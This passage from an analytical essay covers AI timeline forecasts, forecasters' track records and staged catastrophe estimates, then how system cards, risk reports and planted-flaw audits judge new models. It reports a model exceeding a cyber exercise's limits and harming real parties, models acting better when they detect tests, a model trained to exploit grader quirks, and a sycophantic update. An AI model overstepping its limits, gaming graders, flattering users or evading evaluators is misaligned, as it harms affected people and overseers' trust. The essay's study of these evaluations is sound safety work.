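After the repair, the accelerating curve matched METR's old measurements much better and the steady curve matched them worse. The team admitted that this was partly luck, because they had never run a backcast before publishing and would have noticed the bug if they had. They checked the corrected speed-ups more carefully, collecting six people's estimates of past speed-ups before looking at what the model implied. Still, those estimates were judgements, and some came from the forecasters themselves.

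The team gave two theoretical arguments for the accelerating curve. First, an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite measured task length, which steady doubling never reaches. Second, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. They responded to the nanosecond example by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, since the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This fix is sensible, but the original code didn't include it.

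The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that the nanosecond result showed something was wrong and that the model needed more uncertainty, but he thought titotal was demanding too close a match with the past. In his view, the acceleration begins only when AI becomes useful for research, so nobody should expect the curve to fit earlier years. He concluded that the criticisms affected the scenario's timing but not the soundness of its basic logic.

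Mowshowitz is right that a new process may not show up in old data, but a model of such a process should include a start date. The AI 2027 code had no start date for the acceleration, so the acceleration applied to the past too, and titotal could fairly test it against old data. If a forecaster then adds a start date, data from before that date no longer provide evidence for or against the acceleration.

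### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, replaced the old model with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model simulates three stages: automating coding, automating the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and AI improving itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median parameters, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's accelerating version did.

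About two of those five years came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and the remaining two came from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff and from updating parameters. The team said these changes to the model had moved their views more than new data had.

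The forecasts then started to get earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", a slightly weaker milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of dating this milestone, one extrapolating company revenue and the other extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2-fold, near the top of the range in a METR study, the same calculation would give spring 2029.

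The three methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. That seems fair, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased. Lifland did see the output of a simplified version before setting his parameters.

In November 2026, METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate is right, an alternative model that gave it a 40% chance would have gained at least a tenfold advantage over that forecast from this result.

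The surprise concerned the part of the model that the team had weakened most in December. Each correction may have been sound, since the bug was real and improvements probably do get harder to find, but the corrected model's forecast was still too slow on this point.

For a quick update, they kept the existing model and selected only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date was later. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but it relies on a small and unusual share of the simulations, and the 1.7-fold speed-up can no longer be used to test the model.

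### Who was right so far?

METR's measurements since the scenario came out allow a better test than any backcast, because nobody could have fitted a curve to them in advance. The table starts from METR's 15-minute measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and extends three simple curves by 14 months, without the extra speed-ups from AI research.

| Curve | Task length in April 2026, at 80% success |
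|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's long-run trend | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2.9 hours |
| Measured | About 3 hours |

The long-run trend was clearly too slow. titotal had agreed with METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than steady doubling, and had criticised the forecasters for starting from the recent, faster rate. The forecasters have done better on the choice of starting rate. But the test hardly distinguishes the two faster curves, since the difference between 2.2 and 2.9 hours is well within the uncertainty of such measurements. So titotal is still right that several curves fit the data.

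In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already seen the pace increase by August 2025. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The faster pace could be the start of continuing acceleration or a change to a new steady rate.

The scenario as a whole was somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the team's estimate was 70% to 90%. The speed-up of AI research was then far behind schedule, yet three months later the team judged it five months ahead. Some of that swing may be real, but some may be measurement error, since METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

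The speed-up has other possible explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold increase in pace at different times. OpenAI's came in 2024 with the first reasoning models, before AI agents were good enough to do much research, so Anthropic's later increase might have the same cause. If so, progress should continue at the new pace without accelerating further, much like the "new normal" curve, one of titotal's six.

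In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks computing power for experiments probably explains part of the change. He adds that faster AI research is weak evidence about whether AI will soon outperform experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

The result of a check also depends on which output is compared. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario's task lengths with those from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's were 111 and 114 times as long. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about a benchmark and wrong by a factor of a hundred about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence in the other direction, although nobody has measured it as directly as a benchmark score.

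### How other forecasts turned out

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than the AI 2027 team did, and most underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions from a forecasting panel he belongs to and from other sources. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were above the panel's average.

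| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
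| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

These five misses are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because better AI models raise all these numbers together. Anyone who underestimated the general pace would get most of them wrong. Todd says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

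Some forecasts did better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

These results are a reason to discount low estimates of catastrophe risk that depend mainly on AI progressing slowly. They provide much less evidence about estimates that are low because the forecaster expects people to keep capable AI under control.

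### Six steps to catastrophe

Some estimates make this distinction explicit by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

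| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
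| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls a common error in such arguments the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver reached that figure by listing six stages that Trump would have to survive and giving him a 50% chance at each.

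Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People forget to update on the earlier steps, even though a candidate who has already survived intense scrutiny and won early states is much stronger than he looked at the start. They are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome. Errors in the individual steps multiply. If the right probability for each of six steps is 80% and a cautious forecaster gives each 65%, the product falls from 26% to 7.5%.

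Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if those probabilities are right and the event can happen only through those steps. Carlsmith states his probabilities conditionally and goes as high as 95%. The objection is therefore a reason to recheck his numbers, particularly the two at 40%, but it doesn't show which of them is too low. The probability of a catastrophe that skips one of his steps would have to be added separately.

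### Is it fair to test on surprises?

Trump's nomination is a reference case with an observed answer, but Yudkowsky picked it because it was a surprise. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2% to each of 1,000 events, about 20 will happen, and a critic could write an essay about those 20 without mentioning the other 980. A fair test would need a list of staged forecasts compiled without knowledge of the outcomes.

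A forecaster can sometimes avoid the bias without such a list. The Republican race had 17 major candidates, and one of them was almost certain to win. Silver wrote only about Trump, but if a forecaster gave all 17 the same six even chances, their probabilities would add up to about 27% instead of nearly 100%. So the procedure, applied to everyone, is too pessimistic by a factor of almost four. This conclusion doesn't depend on who won, so it would have been just as sound in August 2015.

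An analyst can run a similar check on AI by describing the good outcome as a chain too. Perhaps humanity avoids catastrophe only if developers notice dangerous behaviour, understand it, agree on a remedy, apply it in time, get competitors to do the same, and keep doing so until 2070. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of catastrophe. If the same person also accepts Carlsmith's 5% estimate for catastrophe, at least one of the chains must contain a mistake. Safety may not require all six conditions, just as catastrophe may not require all of Carlsmith's steps.

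### Averaging over uncertain steps

Carlsmith gave one number for each step, but people disagree widely about these numbers. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), a forecaster who writes as Froolow collected many people's estimates for the steps and repeatedly drew a value for each from the spread of answers. The central estimate of the probability of catastrophe was only about 1.6%.

How much to infer from a low central estimate depends on two choices. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the experts give each of six steps a 90% probability and the other half give each step 30%.

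| Method | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Draw each step separately and take the median | 2% |
| Draw each step separately and take the average | 4.7% |
| Keep each expert's answers together and take the average | 27% |

All three rows use the same opinions. Drawing each step separately mixes one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next, so hardly any simulated path is dangerous at every step. Separate draws would be reasonable if the disagreements were unrelated. But people who expect AI to be hard to align often also expect it to be hard to stop, and in that case the last row is closer to what the group believes.

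Changing the pool of experts or the shape of the distributions would test whether such a result is stable, but not whether it is too low. To test that, an analyst could collect estimates for chains of events that will finish within a year or two, combine them in the same way, and compare the results with how often the final events occur. The analyst should also ask each person directly for the probability of the final event. A large gap between that answer and the product of the person's probabilities for the individual steps would be a warning, even before the outcome is known.

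### Is there any suitable reference class?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole exercise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a probability can come from a reference class of similar cases, from theory, or from subjective judgement. An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of a large asteroid impact partly from physics. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no sufficiently similar past events and no adequate theory, which leaves only subjective judgement. And since catastrophes are rare or unique, nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging them.

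Suitable reference classes may exist for some steps of a catastrophe estimate, even if none exists for the whole. Many forecasts of when AI would reach a certain capability have resolved, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. This record helps check Carlsmith's first step but not the fifth, for which there are no cases at all, and the product of the steps' probabilities can't be more reliable than the least reliable one.

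Mowshowitz also answers, in his review of the AI 2027 dispute, that people can't postpone their decisions until better models exist. Someone who ignores AI when choosing a career is in effect betting that AI will make little difference. An explicit estimate at least lets others find the bug, as titotal did.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. titotal likewise recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty, and Lifland's team largely agrees. But this works better for minor precautions than for drastic ones. A government can require companies to report dangerous incidents whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but it needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to decide whether halting AI development is worth the sacrifice.

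## How system cards and risk reports compare new AI models with known ones

A company has to decide whether to release a new AI model long before anyone can check a forecast of catastrophe. Leading developers publish some of their reasoning in a system card, which describes one AI model's abilities, behaviour in safety tests and safeguards. System cards grew out of the "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. These were short documents on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. In a risk report, which is broader, a developer argues how likely its most capable AI models, including unreleased ones, are to cause a catastrophe.

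To support these arguments, developers compare the new AI model with something they already understand. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against what the developer intended. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of their behaviour. The first two reasons rely on reference cases.

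### The previous model

The most common reference case is an earlier AI model that the developer has already judged acceptable. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

METR (2026) made a similar comparison of capabilities before the release by running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR considered this consistent with a roughly normal step forward, but needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

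The agreed answer about an earlier model rests partly on the observation that people have used it without catastrophe. But that record is weak evidence about a flaw that appears rarely or only becomes dangerous in a more capable model. The answer also rests on the assumption that the developer's tests would have found any serious flaw. If the tests can't detect some kind of flaw, both models will get low scores and the new one will look as safe as the old one. For the same reason, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of new ones aren't fully independent reasons for confidence.

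An incident with Mythos 5 shows how much results depend on how a test is set up. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models.

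This means that a low score in Anthropic's automated assessment was a poor guide to behaviour in this setting. The comparison with Opus 4.8 could still hold, because Opus 4.8 might have behaved just as badly in the same exercise. Running both models through it would show whether the newer one is worse.

Even a good test can miss a slow decline if it compares each AI model only with the one before. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated conversations and the previous model misbehaved in 20 of them. The new model's true rate is 15% higher, so it should misbehave in about 23. Chance alone gives the difference between two such counts a standard deviation of about 6.5, so the developer will reasonably call the two models similar. If every new model is 15% worse than the one before, the tenth successor will misbehave in about 81 conversations, four times as many as the original.

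At Anthropic's recent pace, ten successors would arrive in about two years. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 on June 9 and the card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

The obvious remedy is to compare each new AI model with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor, since the difference between 20 and 81 is easy to see. This only works if all the models are run on the same test. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to its system card. Updating a flawed test is sensible, but the developer then has to run the old models on the new version. Even then, an old model may have behaved well only because it wasn't capable enough to do anything worse.

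Developers also use thresholds that stay the same from one release to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind adds a margin by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the dangerous level.

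However, developers can change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. The new thresholds may be better, but anyone who wants to know whether the risk has grown should also apply the old ones to the new AI models.

### Human novices and experts

System cards also compare AI models with people. The June system card for Mythos 5 includes an evaluation based on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. When researchers introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own areas, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

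The experts' scores are measured, but the link between those scores and danger is assumed. If an AI model scores far below the experts, people can agree that it probably can't replace one. A score above theirs doesn't show that the model could guide someone through making a weapon, because laboratory work also requires physical skill, and an expert who scores 22% on difficult written questions may be very good in the lab. Leading AI models passed this baseline in 2025, so it can no longer show that a new model is safe.

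To measure how much a model helps novices, developers usually rely on uplift trials. In one trial, which Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high.

The size of such a ratio depends heavily on how well the control group scores with only the internet. When that group scores 25%, a perfect score with the AI model is four times as high, and if it had scored 50%, the limit would be two. A developer that promises extra safeguards above a threefold increase would therefore never have to apply them if it recruited a control group knowledgeable enough to score 50%. It is safer to set the threshold on the score that people reach with the AI model and to report the ratio separately.

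### AI models that are already public

Developers sometimes argue that releasing a model adds little risk because attackers can already get one nearly as good. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models before publishing its weights, which let anyone run and modify it. To imitate what an attacker might do, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On most of the tests, at least one of the existing models came close to matching that version.

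Anyone can observe that the other models are public, but the comparison doesn't establish whether they are safe. It can show that a new release increases the risk only slightly, even if the risk is already high.

The argument also causes a problem when several developers use it. Suppose that, out of 100 criminal groups, two would succeed in an attack without AI and ten would succeed with either of two equally good AI models, or both. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks while the other remains available, yet the two models together are responsible for eight successful attacks. A regulator who wants to know the total risk should compare the world with both models to the world with neither.

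Comparing a new AI model with known ones is least useful for the most capable models, because they may have no public equivalent. METR's 38 tasks included some that only Mythos 5 could solve, so public models provided no evidence about what people would do with the abilities needed to solve them.

### AI models with planted flaws

Researchers can create a reference case with a known answer by training an AI model to have a flaw and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train AI models with automated graders, which can have quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers taught an AI model about a list of such quirks and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others on the list without being rewarded for it, so it had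 apparently learned to pursue whatever it believed graders would score highly.

Four teams then investigated the AI model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to discover it. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own AI models, but less so for outside auditors, who often lack that access.

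Bricken, Wang and colleagues tried to automate such audits in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the figure rose to 42%. A different agent, which searched broadly for strange behaviour, found seven of ten planted quirks. The researchers also had an agent write tests for a suspected flaw, and these distinguished the flawed model from an unmodified one 88% of the time.

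The unmodified model is a negative control. The exercise with four teams had no such control, because every team investigated the flawed model, so it can't show how often they would have reported a flaw in a sound one. False alarms matter a lot if most AI models are sound. Suppose 10% of AI models have a hidden flaw and an audit catches 70% of those. If it also raises an alarm for 20% of the sound models, only 28% of its alarms are correct, compared with about 80% if it does so for 2% of them.

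Even if an audit found every planted flaw, its detection rate would remain quite uncertain, because researchers have usually planted only a few. If an audit detects each of ten flaws independently with probability p, it finds all ten with probability p^10, which is below 5% when p is less than 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. Finding ten out of ten therefore gives a 95% lower bound of only about 74% on the detection rate. The table shows the same bound for other results.

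| Planted flaws found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

These bounds apply only to flaws like the planted ones. They give no lower bound for flaws that arise in ordinary training, because the planted flaws aren't a random sample of those.

Planted flaws probably differ from flaws that develop during ordinary training. Researchers can plant only flaws they can describe. They also usually plant them with a short burst of training on narrow material, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that such training leaves easily read traces inside an AI model. A flaw that develops over months of varied training might not leave such traces.

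The difference between planted and natural flaws could matter more than the number of planted flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit catches 90% of natural flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

Developers could get better evidence by auditing old AI models whose natural flaws people discovered later. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. Auditors who had never heard of the problem could examine that version alongside several that didn't have it. Such a test would not cover flaws that nobody has ever found, but it would check the auditors' findings against an observed flaw that nobody planted.

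### METR agrees that the risk is low, but not with the reasons

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI models was very low but not negligible. It extended this conclusion to future AI models within certain limits, so it was meant to make the models it assessed into reference cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on experience with previous AI models and on the limited capabilities of the assessed models.

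METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Planted flaws don't necessarily help with this problem, because a model with a simple quirk may have no reason to hide it.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October and covers the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

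Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the AI models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

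So METR accepted the answer but doubted that the method would have given a different one if the risk had been higher. A scheme that rates every AI system as safe has the same fault. Anthropic has some positive controls for its audits, but an audit is only one part of a risk report. To test the whole procedure, a developer could plant a serious flaw in an AI model and give the results of all the usual tests to report writers who don't know about the flaw. If they concluded that the risk was low, the developer would know not to rely on the procedure when it gave the same verdict for other models.

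METR's main reason for agreeing, limited capabilities, may also not last. The argument is strong while it holds, because an AI model with limited capabilities is safe regardless of its goals. But in June METR was already unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, and in November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

### How fast is "twice as fast"?

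Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI and not from, say, more computing power. The reference case is therefore a past period, and the answer is its observed pace, at least if the benchmarks measure progress well.

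METR (2026) had already found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review.

The August report called AI's effect on research significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the effect did exceed a factor of 2, although it considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

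For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also collects earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards.

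| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. A developer that compares only its released models may therefore be late to notice an acceleration.

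The estimate of 1.4 is the most important reason for doubt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considered. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with them misleading. Under the first explanation, Anthropic could still be well below the threshold.

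The reference period may have the opposite effect. Anthropic's policy refers to a time before AI contributed much, but programmers were already using AI in 2025. If AI had sped up research by 10% during METR's reference period, a speedup of 1.9 times relative to that period would be about 2.1 times relative to research without AI. The choice of baseline can put an estimate this close to the threshold on either side of it.

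*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. On the central estimate, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

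Anthropic largely came to agree with this view. In early November, it warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, but not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, either observation or expectation is enough to meet the threshold, so the disagreement about the current speed didn't have to be settled first.

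Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, particularly if the danger is faster AI progress. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Readers of the public version can check how the estimate of 1.9 changes with the choice of models and reference period, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest.
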